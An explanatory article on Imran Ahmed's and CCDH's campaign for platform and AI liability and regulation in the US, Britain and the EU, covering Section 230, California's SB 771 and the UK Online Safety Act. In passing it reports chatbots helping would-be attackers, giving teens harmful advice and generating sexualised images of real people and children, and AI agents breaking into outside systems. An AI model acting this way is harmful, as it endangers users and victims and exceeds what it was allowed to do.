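# Imran Ahmed's campaign for AI and platform accountability laws in the United States and Britain

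## Who is Imran Ahmed, and what does he want the law to do?

Imran Ahmed is a British political strategist who founded and runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American non-profit. CCDH tests social media platforms and AI chatbots for harmful content and campaigns for laws that would hold their owners responsible for it. Ahmed has given evidence to committees of the US Congress and the British Parliament since 2021, and in October 2026 he testified on AI before the New York City Council. His core demands have stayed fairly constant. He wants the law to require companies to open their systems to inspection and to let victims of a company's negligence sue it.

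### From Labour politics to CCDH

Before CCDH, Ahmed advised the Labour MPs Andy Slaughter and Hilary Benn, and in 2016 he ran communications for Angela Eagle's short campaign to replace Jeremy Corbyn as Labour leader. A Skoll Foundation biography dates the start of CCDH to that year and gives two motives: antisemitism on the British left, and the murder of Ahmed's colleague Jo Cox, a Labour MP, by a white supremacist radicalised online.

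The Center for Countering Digital Hate registered as a British company in October 2018 under the name Brixton Endeavours Limited and took its present name in August 2019. Its American arm registered as a non-profit in 2021, and the two share a chief executive. The center's website describes its funders only as philanthropic trusts and members of the public. In 2020 the BBC named three of the trusts: the Pears Foundation, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the Barrow Cadbury Trust.

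CCDH's political links are in dispute. One of its early directors was Morgan McSweeney, who also ran Labour Together, a group within Labour politics, and later became chief of staff to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. In his book *The Fraud*, Paul Holden argues that Labour Together was a means of replacing Corbyn with someone to his right. He says CCDH and its sister campaign, Stop Funding Fake News, developed using Labour Together's resources, which included £740,000 in donations declared late. He also says they focused on left-wing outlets that supported Corbyn, above all *The Canary*.

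CCDH presents itself as non-partisan, and it has also campaigned against Breitbart, *The Daily Wire* and the far-right commentator Katie Hopkins. When Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded its records in 2023, CCDH denied taking US government money and produced documents that it said showed a bipartisan approach. That reply did not address Holden's charge that a Labour faction built CCDH for its own ends. McSweeney's directorship is on the public record, but neither that nor CCDH's targeting of both left and right settles whether the charge is true.

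### How a campaign runs

The usual sequence is a test, a report, press coverage, a policy demand and then testimony. An early case concerned Meta's virtual-reality metaverse, which the company's executives had promised to make safe from the first day. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) went into VRChat, a popular social app on Meta's headsets, recorded the abuse they encountered, reported it to Meta and got no answer. According to CCDH's blog post *STAR Framework* (2023), its staff began 2022 by taking these findings to legislators and regulators. By September the study was one of the main pieces of evidence in CCDH's policy programme.

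Ahmed and CCDH have also used *Killer Apps*, a report in which eight of ten AI chatbots helped would-be attackers, to campaign for new laws. In April 2026 Ahmed cited it in a lecture, the news agency AFP reported the figure, and he called for new laws. In May Kaun (2026), CCDH's head of public affairs, presented its AI research alongside its policy programme. On 5 October New York City Council opened an AI oversight hearing that the city calls the first of its kind in the world (CBS News, *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, 2026). The next day *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed CCDH's own account of Ahmed's testimony. The account repeated the eight-in-ten figure and ended with an appeal for donations.

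The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) says its goal is to raise "the economic and reputational costs" for platforms, so bad press coverage of its findings is itself part of the penalty. Ahmed is open about his role. "I'm a campaigner, I'm an advocate," he said in *Profiles in Tech*, a Tech'ed Up podcast episode recorded soon after a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company X against CCDH in March 2024.

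### The argument

Ahmed's case, put together from his signed writing and his evidence, runs like this:

1. Companies profit from designs that cause harm.
2. They do not bear the cost of that harm.
3. Their voluntary promises do not fix it.
4. So the law must impose transparency and liability.

Ahmed's first premise is an empirical claim about how social media companies make money. His introduction to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *STAR Framework* (2022) describes social media as an old-fashioned advertising business: platforms sell attention, so their algorithms promote controversy because it holds attention. He told MPs, in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), that nobody can persuade the companies to filter out hate and extremism because these "are drivers of revenue".

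He tends to state this in its strongest form. In 2022 he wrote that growth is the companies' "only concern", and his main evidence was an internal memo in which a Meta executive called connecting more people good in itself. One memo is not enough to support that claim. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Building a Safe and Accountable Internet* (2024) offers better evidence, drawn from a lawsuit by 33 US state attorneys general. According to their complaint, Meta's own research found that hiding "like" counts on Instagram helped users' mental health and would cost about 1% of advertising revenue. Meta made the feature optional and left it off by default. This example ties a specific design choice to revenue, but it is only one choice, and the account of it comes from the company's opponents in court. Ahmed also told Tech'ed Up that platforms are destroying their own long-term profitability.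 If he is right, the premise holds only for short-term profit.

The second premise is that companies escape costs that fall on outsiders, which economists call externalities, a term Ahmed used in his 2024 introduction. He blames Section 230, the 1996 US provision that protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post. How far that protection reaches is a legal question, but whether companies escape the costs in other ways is a factual one. CCDH's own practice complicates the factual claim, since its appeals to advertisers can work only if platforms bear some of the cost without any change in the law.

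CCDH's tests bear most directly on the third premise because they compare what a company promised with what its product did. Ahmed also told the Home Affairs Committee that platforms have long had the means to catch extremism but lack the will, since YouTube immediately catches an uploaded video containing five seconds of a Taylor Swift song. The comparison is loose, because matching a known recording is much easier than judging whether a new video incites hatred.

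There are also counterexamples. The podcast's host, Niki Christoff, a former Google employee, told Ahmed that Google had begun removing revenge pornography after an internal debate. In *Killer Apps*, two chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI, consistently refused to help. These cases are still consistent with a weaker premise, that voluntary safety measures are uneven and companies can withdraw them. Ahmed told MPs that X had relaxed its standards and that Google and Meta had followed.

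The conclusion also requires that legal compulsion do more good than harm, including to lawful speech, which no test of a platform can show. Ahmed responds that he does not want governments to draw up lists of what people may say. "Transparency and accountability are not censorship," he said in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026), after a judge dismissed his suit to stop the US government from deporting him over his work. This is persuasive for disclosure rules but less so for the rest of the programme, because CCDH's definition of safe design includes systems that remove harmful content or limit its spread, and CCDH counts disinformation as harmful.

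### The STAR Framework

CCDH's policy programme is the STAR Framework, which stands for safety by design, transparency, accountability and responsibility. It grew out of a summit CCDH held in Washington in May 2022. CCDH published the first version that September and a revised one in September 2024. Ahmed told Tech'ed Up that transparency, accountability and responsibility are supposed to produce safety by design.

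Safety by design means that a company tests a product and builds in protections before releasing it, then keeps checking as the product changes. The matching legal demand is a duty of care, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate defined in 2024 as a duty that would require companies to use reasonable care in designing their services to avoid foreseeable harm to users, particularly children.

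Transparency covers algorithms, the enforcement of a platform's own rules, and advertising. CCDH wants a law requiring companies to disclose their algorithmic design and internal measurements when a regulator asks, because companies now choose which numbers to publish. Several report "prevalence", the views of rule-breaking posts divided by all views on the platform. CCDH prefers "discoverability", which divides by views on the relevant topic alone. If vaccine misinformation gets one million views on a platform with ten billion views, ten million of them on vaccines, prevalence is 0.01% and discoverability is 10%. Both figures are correct, but prevalence describes an average user's feed, while discoverability describes what a person looking for vaccine information will find. Only someone with the underlying data can calculate both. CCDH also wants legal protection for independent researchers,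 which would benefit CCDH itself, since X has sued it.

Accountability means that companies answer to a public body outside their control. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) asked for an independent digital regulator with the power to demand information and levy fines. It had been more flexible in 2022, when it accepted that the right body would depend on a country's legal culture and that in the United States the courts might fill much of that role.

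Ahmed wants the law to hold senior executives responsible as well as companies, with penalties modelled on health and safety and corporate manslaughter law. In the United States, he mainly wants to narrow Section 230 so that injured users can sue.

### Suing afterwards and duties beforehand

Ahmed's campaign involves two legal tools, liability and regulation. Liability lets a person who has suffered harm sue a company. A court decides whether the company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the harm. A company that loses pays damages, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. With regulation, the legislature writes duties into law, such as assessing a product's risks before launch, and an agency can fine a company that neglects them even if nobody has yet been harmed.

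Lawsuits and regulation each have a weakness that the other partly covers. A lawsuit needs a victim and proof of causation, so it suits the case of a child injured after following a chatbot's instructions far better than the gradual spread of conspiracy theories. But lawsuits also force documents into the open, which is how the Instagram research came to light. Regulation can address diffuse harms, but only if the regulator acts. In October 2025, Ahmed complained to MPs that Britain's Ofcom had not opened a single investigation into a major platform.

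Ahmed told Tech'ed Up that government should ensure transparency and provide an institution that companies answer to. Public debate and the market would do much of the remaining work of holding companies accountable, and the courts would deal with serious negligence. He is not asking for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even when it has done nothing wrong, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate also rules it out.

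CCDH has been less consistent about whether a country needs both tools. Its 2022 text treated a British-style duty of care and American-style litigation as two routes to the same end. By 2024 it was calling meaningful safety and accountability "simply impossible" in the United States without reform of Section 230, while praising the European Union for an approach it called "accountability not liability". A difference in the law partly justifies this contrast. Since 2000, European law has protected platforms only if they remove illegal material once they know about it, and Section 230 has no such condition. But "impossible" is an overstatement, because the same document records that the US Federal Trade Commission fined Meta $5 billion in 2019 for deceiving consumers, with Section 230 fully in force.

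### From feeds to chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) applied this programme to generative AI early. Its post *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, from about April 2023, followed a test of Google's Bard chatbot and called the chatbot's failings "a similar problem" to those of social media, in that nobody had curated the material or applied rules to it. The post went through the four parts of STAR and asked lawmakers to hold AI companies legally responsible for the harm their systems generate. But the revised framework of September 2024 was still about social media and discussed AI mainly as a tool for moderating posts.

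Ahmed's position has changed. In October 2025 he described generative AI to the Home Affairs Committee mainly as a source of content for the platforms, and so as something that made an existing problem worse. He said that sending a message to one more person already cost nothing, and that making the message now costs nothing either, so propagandists can produce material, test it for engagement and refine it.

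Six months later he distinguished AI from social media. "Social media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one," he told the Cambridge Disinformation Summit, according to the AFP report *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Feeds amplify harmful content, whereas chatbots generate it and tailor it to one person, often at a vulnerable moment. CCDH had tested ChatGPT for this kind of danger in 2025. Ahmed carried the third premise over from social media to AI. He said it had taken a decade to learn that social media companies would not regulate themselves, and that the same lesson about AI would become undeniable in perhaps 18 months.

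Ahmed therefore treats the two as different mechanisms with the same corporate cause and the same cure. The other premises apply less easily to AI. Outrage in a feed plausibly sells advertising, but it is much harder to see what a company earns when its chatbot helps someone plan an attack. Rushed or underfunded safety work would explain that better. In the lecture, as AFP reported it, Ahmed based his argument on intimacy and personalisation and did not mention revenue. CCDH has also only partly adapted its wording to AI. Its website now includes AI products in its definition of safety by design, but still defines transparency in terms of platform algorithms, rule enforcement and advertising. The questions in the 2023 post, about training data and fail-safes, were more useful.

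The largest difference between chatbots and social media feeds is legal liability. Section 230 protects a service from liability for what other people supply, but a chatbot composes its own answers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate noted in 2023 that such output is "not strictly user-generated content" and that it was therefore uncertain whether Section 230 applied. An injured user of a chatbot may already be able to sue where an injured user of a feed cannot.

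## What has he asked of American legislators?

On 9 December 2021 Ahmed testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee's subcommittee on consumer protection. The members were considering seven bills, none of which would have changed Section 230. The committee's chair, Frank Pallone, said a hearing the week before had examined that law, according to the official record, *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2024).

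Ahmed said the bills together were a big step forward and singled out four, none of which Congress enacted. The KIDS Act would have banned design features such as autoplay on services for children. The Social Media DATA Act would have opened platforms' advertising records to academic researchers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The DETOUR Act targeted "dark patterns", screens designed to trick users into consenting. The FTC Whistleblower Act would have protected and rewarded employees who reported wrongdoing to the agency.

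He argued hardest for the whistleblower bill. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had recently leaked the company's internal research, and Ahmed told the subcommittee that few people could afford to do the same. He also said that leaked documents go out of date. Since Haugen copied hers, Facebook had become Meta and moved into virtual reality.

He said little about Section 230. He said there was "no silver bullet" and that the 1996 law showed the limits of "a single solution based on one core principle". He was criticizing Section 230 but not calling for its repeal, which would also be a single solution.

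His language later hardened. He said American platforms have "an absolute get-out-of-jail-free card" in *CCDH's CEO Imran Ahmed at the 2023 Eradicate Hate Global Summit*, a speech published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). The following year, in a signed text for CCDH (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024), he looked forward to companies losing their "complete unaccountability under Section 230".

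### Whom Section 230 protects

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Courts usually apply this as a three-part test. A defendant is immune if it is an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher (for instance, by blaming it for leaving a post up), and somebody else provided the content.

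Most of the argument about AI is about who provided the content. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing that content, so a service that helps write something unlawful can lose its protection even if a user wrote the rest.

Suppose a text advises diabetics to stop taking insulin and fast instead, and a teenager who follows the advice ends up in hospital.

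If a user posted the text, the teenager's lawsuit against the platform will almost certainly fail, because it blames the platform for publishing what somebody else wrote. American courts have held since 1997 that this is so even if the platform knew about the post and ignored complaints. The teenager can still sue the author, if anyone can find them.

If the platform's algorithm put the same post into the teenager's feed unasked, the result may depend on where the teenager sues. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the federal appeals court for New York held that choosing and arranging other people's material is what publishers do, so the immunity applies. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge". The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, so the immunity did not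 apply. The Supreme Court left the question open in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023).

If a chatbot wrote the text, the company cannot attribute it to another user. Its own system chose the words, so the company looks like at least a part-creator. Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who wrote Section 230 with the Democrat Ron Wyden, said in 2023 that the law would not protect ChatGPT when it creates unlawful content. Wyden, now a senator, told an audience at the Cato Institute that protecting AI companies over what their products generate is "not what 230 is all about", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The law firm Crowell & Moring is more guarded, warning clients in *Section 230 Reform* that courts "may conclude" that a model creating entirely new content falls outside the immunity.

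One reason for the caution is that the authors' opinion does not bind a court. The insulin example is also an easy case, because the chatbot composed the advice itself. A chatbot that searches the web and quotes a page word for word acts much like a search engine, and search engines have the immunity. A user may also supply most of the harmful material in the prompt and ask the chatbot only to tidy it.

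Even without the immunity, the teenager would have to prove negligence to hold the company liable, and the company could argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output. At a panel for congressional staff recorded by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do in building chatbots is expressive, and that neither extreme view of the question is right.

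In the best-known case so far, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, rather than under Section 230. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, saying she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

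Ahmed's case against Section 230 is therefore strongest for social media, where he first made it. But "complete unaccountability" overstates the immunity even there, because it has never covered federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and Congress removed some sex-trafficking claims from it in 2018. Plaintiffs can also sue over a product's design instead of its content. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's driving speed, because the claim did not depend on anyone's post.

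### Repeal, sunset or a narrower immunity

Ahmed's statements fit a narrower immunity best. Neither his 2021 testimony nor CCDH's 2024 programme called for outright repeal.

Some senators want to go further. In December 2025 Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), the announcement from Durbin's office, presents the bill as a way for people harmed online to sue. The bill shares Ahmed's aim, but that alone does not make repeal one of his demands.

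A sunset is risky because its effect depends on what Congress does in the two years. If members agree on a replacement, it could be the narrower immunity Ahmed seems to want. Otherwise, small forums as well as Meta would lose the whole protection. Courts would then have to work out liability from older principles, which gave platforms an incentive not to moderate. In 1991 a court excused CompuServe, which did not review what users posted, but in 1995 another court held Prodigy responsible for a user's post because it moderated its boards. Wyden calls this the "moderator's dilemma" and says Section 230 was meant to fix it. Full repeal could bring it back and discourage the moderation that CCDH wants more of.

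The bill's prospects looked poor when its supporters promoted it at a news conference. Courthouse News reported that Durbin had not yet arranged a hearing and wanted to consult Graham before asking for one. Richard Blumenthal, a co-sponsor, said he wanted the Kids Online Safety Act to reach the Senate floor because it had stronger bipartisan support, according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. That bill would give platforms a duty of care towards children, which is close to what CCDH asked for in 2024. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

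Two other bills deal with AI directly. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in 2023, would settle by statute whether Section 230 covers chatbots. Hawley tried to pass it without a recorded vote that December, but Ted Cruz objected. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a duty of care for chatbot companies and favors duties written into law over voluntary commitments. A statutory duty of care would probably help injured AI users more than repealing an immunity that may not apply to AI.

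### SB 771 and the free-speech objection

California came close to enacting the kind of liability Ahmed favours. Its Senate Bill 771 would have exposed social media companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue to civil penalties if they violated, or helped others violate, state civil rights laws on threats, intimidation and harassment. The maximum would have been $1 million for an intentional violation and $500,000 for a reckless one, and a court could have doubled either if the victim was a child. CCDH supported the bill but did not sponsor it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 771* (2025) lists eight co-sponsors, including the Consumer Federation of California and the Children's Advocacy Institute.

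The bill addressed the recommended-post problem. It would have let courts treat the use of an algorithm to relay content as the platform's own act, separate from the message relayed, and required them to assume that the company knew how its algorithms worked. This resembles the reasoning in *Anderson*. But a state cannot avoid a federal immunity by relabelling the conduct, so a court that followed *Force* would probably have blocked many of the claims.

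Opponents said the bill would silence lawful speech. *California wants to make platforms pay for offensive user posts*, from the free-speech group FIRE, argues that a platform cannot know which posts somebody will later call a civil rights violation, so it will remove anything hateful or controversial to be safe. The bill does create that incentive, because a platform could owe $1 million for leaving up an unlawful threat but would owe nothing for deleting a lawful insult.

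The trade groups that opposed SB 771 were less careful. They told legislators that penalties could reach billions "for each violation", when the bill capped each one at $1 million, or $2 million in cases involving a child. They also cited *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) as a decision upholding Section 230. The Supreme Court decided that case on other grounds, holding that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely by hosting and recommending material from the group behind it. The ruling still hurts SB 771 because it shows how hard it is to prove that a recommendation algorithm "aids" a crime.

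Industry groups were also a small part of the opposition, which included about 60 organisations. Many of these were Arab-American, Muslim or pro-Palestinian groups, while most of the bill's supporters were Jewish community organisations. People on opposite sides over Israel and Gaza often disagree about which slogans are threats and which are political speech. A platform facing large penalties would have to make that judgement millions of times, mostly with automated systems.

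CCDH answered in its letter of support that California law already forbids every person and corporation to engage in hate crimes, harassment and intimidation, and that the bill only clarified how those laws apply online. This fairly answers the objection that the bill would have outlawed new kinds of speech. It does not address over-removal, because a nervous company may delete speech that the law allows.

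Ahmed also makes his usual reply that accountability is not censorship. In 2021 he told Congress that the rules should balance "dialogue, privacy, safety, and prosperity". The negligence standard he favours would help, since a platform that took sensible precautions could defend itself over the posts it missed, but it would still have to pay for that defence. Section 230 now ends many such cases before the expensive exchange of documents, and a narrower immunity would end fewer of them that early.

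Small companies would feel that cost most. Wyden says he and Cox wrote Section 230 to protect startups because "the big guys can always take care of themselves". A legislature can spare small firms, as SB 771 does with its revenue threshold, but a plain repeal would affect companies of every size. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* argues more broadly that many of the proposals rest on misunderstandings of what the law does.

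The objection is different for chatbots, because a chatbot that refuses to answer doesn't silence any user, though it does limit what people can find out. At the congressional panel, Iorio was worried about officials who want to control the information and opinions that people encounter. A rule against helping teenagers starve themselves raises little of that concern, but a rule against "disinformation", which CCDH counts among the harms, raises a great deal.

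SB 771 passed the Assembly by 51 votes to 2, and the Senate approved the final text by 30 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB771*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, and the veto stood. In his letter, quoted in part by The Washington Times (2025), he argued that the state should strengthen its laws if they prove inadequate. This used CCDH's own argument against the bill, since if existing law already covers the conduct, it should be tried first. On the same day Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots and lets injured users sue the operators.

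### The moratorium on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025, while California was debating SB 771, the House passed a budget bill that would have banned the enforcement of state and local laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 771* (2025) describes recommendation algorithms as a form of AI, so a platform could have argued that the ban applied to the California bill.

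The Senate had to change the text because its rules for budget bills exclude provisions that are not really about money. Cruz's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding, so a state that wanted the new money would have to suspend its AI laws. At the end of June he and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. The exceptions did not apply to laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics said this made the exceptions nearly worthless. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

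The margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the compromise had collapsed the outcome was clear, and Cruz himself voted for removal.

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, when House Republican leaders failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again used broadband money as leverage. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress to override those it considered too burdensome. States meanwhile kept legislating, and New York's RAISE Act now sets safety rules for developers of the largest models.

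There is a good case for uniform federal rules. A company trains one model and offers it everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting policy for the whole country. Jessica Rich, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, made a similar argument about privacy at the hearing where Ahmed testified in 2021. She said that honest companies spend heavily to work through a tangle of laws while unscrupulous ones exploit the gaps, and that the largest platforms gain because they can afford to comply. But Rich wanted Congress to pass a strong federal law, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

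There is little record of Ahmed's part in the fight over the moratorium. More than 100 organisations signed a letter against it on 19 May 2025, but it is unclear whether CCDH was among them. A signature would show that CCDH opposed the moratorium, but not that it changed any votes. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, and they had far more influence over Republican senators than a group that the party's House investigators had accused of promoting censorship. Ahmed had good reason to oppose the moratorium, because state legislatures were the most likely to pass the laws he wanted, but no evidence supports crediting him with its defeat.

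### The New York City Council hearing

Cities could legislate too, and the House moratorium would have covered them. On 5 October 2026 Ahmed testified at a hearing on AI held by the full New York City Council. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to the index in BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). According to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, the council called it after AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including those of federal agencies, and the announced witnesses included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and former employees of AI companies.

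The council was considering ten bills. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, set out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. Introduction 2602 would require outside validation of an AI system before anyone could market, sell or deploy it in the city. Introductions 2600 and 2605 would create a private right to sue and pay bounties to whistleblowers. Others cover chatbots, disclosure, incident reports and deepfakes.

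According to CCDH's own account, relayed by *Media Monitor*, Ahmed told the council that companies' promises were not enough and supported AI safety measures. Outside validation, the right to sue and rewards for whistleblowers all fit what he has asked for elsewhere, but the account mentions no specific bill, so it is unclear whether he backed these particular versions.

Tomkowitz's best objection is to the drafting. He argues that the definitions of "AI model" and "chatbot" are so broad that they could cover ordinary customer service software, and that some bills would make companies comply with standards nobody has written yet. Validation before release makes sense for a system that might help someone plan an attack, but much less for one that answers questions about a parcel. He also argues that city rules would add to the patchwork, particularly now that the state has the RAISE Act.

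He and Ahmed are closer on whistleblowers. The Chamber supports protecting employees who report public safety concerns in good faith but opposes the bounties, which it says would encourage speculative litigation. In 2021 Ahmed told Congress that the incentives and the protections were both "critical".

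## What has he sought in Britain and the European Union, and why has Washington objected?

In Britain and the European Union, Ahmed has mainly asked for regulation rather than liability. Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, covers search engines, sites that publish pornography, and services where users can see what other users post. It applies to foreign companies if enough people in Britain use their services.

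Every company covered must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal material, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove such material quickly once it knows about it. If children are likely to use a service, the company must also protect them from some lawful material, such as posts that promote eating disorders. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography have had to check users' ages. The duties concern a company's systems, so one illegal post does not by itself put it in breach.

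The communications regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice, demands information from companies and audits them. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to cut off a service's payments and advertising, or to block the service in Britain. But the Act does not give injured users a new right to sue, the change Ahmed most wants in the United States.

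### What he asked Parliament for

Ahmed was the first witness before the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, a group of MPs and peers, on 9 September 2021. The chair, the Conservative MP Damian Collins, opened by declaring that he sat on CCDH's board as a volunteer, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). The declaration was proper, but CCDH could later cite the support of a committee that one of its board members had led. In 2022 Collins was briefly the minister responsible for the bill.

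Ahmed told the committee that the draft did not deal directly with hate and misinformation, let platforms "mark their own homework" in audits, and was too weak on criminal liability.

Ahmed got most of what he wanted on audits. In written evidence to MPs in 2022, he welcomed a new power for Ofcom to audit platforms itself.

He got much less on criminal liability. The final Act makes senior managers criminally liable only in narrow circumstances, such as when a company fails to answer Ofcom's demands for information. Ahmed had wanted prosecutions to be possible where companies repeatedly failed to act on vaccine misinformation that cost lives. Suzanne Webb, a Conservative MP, pointed out that this would require evidence of a direct link between the posts and the harm. Ahmed answered that there were "myriad ways" to connect the two, though he accepted that the link would not always be clear.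 He had just told her that each exposure to misinformation made a person 7.8% less likely to get vaccinated. He seems to have meant an experiment by Sahil Loomba and colleagues, in which the share of people who said they would definitely accept a vaccine fell by about six percentage points after they saw a set of false posts. The experiment measured what people said they would do, so it does not prove that a company caused a death.

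Misinformation was the hardest of the three. In 2022 Ahmed asked for the bill to name it as a type of content harmful to adults, which platforms would have to "mitigate and manage". But when the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones had earlier asked him how a law could define harm to society, he had replied, "luckily that is not my job". In November 2022 ministers dropped the duties on lawful content harmful to adults. The Act does make it a crime to knowingly send a false message with intent to cause real harm, but this offence does not cover people who believe the rumours they repeat.

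In 2022 he also asked for independent researchers to have access to platforms' data, and for Ofcom to be able to act against small but dangerous sites. CCDH had found that three forums for "incels", an online subculture hostile to women, drew hundreds of thousands of British views a month. Parliament later let ministers apply the Act's strictest duties to small sites because of their features alone, but ministers chose thresholds that still require at least seven million British users. A separate law in 2025 gave ministers the power to set up a system for giving researchers access to platforms' data.

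### Emergency powers after the 2024 riots

Ahmed also warned in 2022 that Ofcom would need to act quickly, for instance against a website created to spread false claims just before an election. In 2024, a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, and false posts described the killer as a Muslim asylum seeker. Riots followed across England and in Northern Ireland. The Act's main duties had not yet taken effect. CCDH met officials that August and then called for an amendment giving Ofcom emergency powers against misinformation that threatened national security or public safety.

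Under a much weaker power already in the Act, ministers can direct Ofcom in such a crisis to make platforms explain publicly how they are responding. A power to order changes would work faster, but officials would be using it when the facts were least certain. After the Southport murders, the police could say that the name circulating online was wrong, but they could not publish the right one for three days because of the suspect's age.

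CCDH and Ahmed have since given different explanations of what went wrong. The emergency proposal is based on there being a gap in the law. The House of Commons science and technology committee supported that view in July 2025, concluding that the Act would have made little difference to the misinformation behind the riots even if fully in force. A month later Ahmed blamed X for not obeying the law, writing in PoliticsHome's *Claims that Online Safety Act curbs free speech ring hollow from platforms* (2025) that CCDH had found extreme incitement to violence still circulating there and no evidence of the systems the Act requires. Both explanations can be right, but a new power is needed only for the false rumours, since many of them are legal and incitement is not.

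### Why chatbots fitted badly

The Act's categories suit services that carry other people's material. In November 2024, Ofcom explained how they apply to chatbots. A chatbot service counts as a user-to-user service if users can share its output with one another, and as a search engine if it searches several websites. If it generates pornography, the age-check rules apply. A chatbot that does none of these things falls outside the Act, even when it gives a child dangerous advice. Yet Ahmed now considers private conversations of this kind to be AI's distinctive danger.

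Ahmed gave his evidence on the bill before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and he was concerned with social media feeds. But it would still have helped to adopt his suggestions to write general principles into the Act to guide decisions as technology changed, and to widen its planned review to cover emerging harms. In 2023, CCDH made a broader demand that AI companies answer for the harm their systems generate, but it did not specify which of the Act's duties a chatbot company should owe.

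In February 2026 Keir Starmer's government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. It used the Crime and Policing Bill to seek a power to amend the Act by regulations. Amending it this way is quicker than passing a new law each time the technology changes, but it leaves the details to ministers, and companies have no new duties until the regulations take effect. Rules on illegal content would also miss much of what CCDH has tested for, such as a chatbot giving a 13-year-old an extreme diet plan, which may not break any criminal law.

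### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers more kinds of harm than the British law. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to elections, public health and children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An outside auditor checks their work. Because the risks can arise from lawful content, the EU law comes closer than the British one to what Ahmed asked Parliament for in 2021.

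Researchers approved by a national regulator can request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, can request data that is already public on the platform, so groups like CCDH stand to benefit. The European Commission enforces the rules for the largest services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Ahmed called the law "landmark" in his 2022 evidence to MPs. In 2023, on a panel with an Ofcom official, he said the United States needed similar legislation, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). CCDH also wanted the law enforced. Its leaked internal documents listed "trigger EU and UK regulatory action" among its priorities, as an American official later pointed out.

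In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. Advertising records and researchers' access are both central to CCDH's programme, but this overlap does not show that CCDH brought about the fine, since the Commission had been investigating X for two years.

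### One case under both laws

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. CCDH estimated from a sample that Grok had produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them depicting children.

Under the British law, X had the main duties because people saw the images on its service. It had to assess the risk of illegal intimate images and child sexual abuse material, take steps to keep users from encountering them, and remove them quickly. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It also considered Grok's separate app, run by X's sister company xAI, but said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because of how the Act treats chatbots. Ofcom could therefore act on an image that Grok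 posted on X, but not on the same image if a user made it in the app and kept it there.

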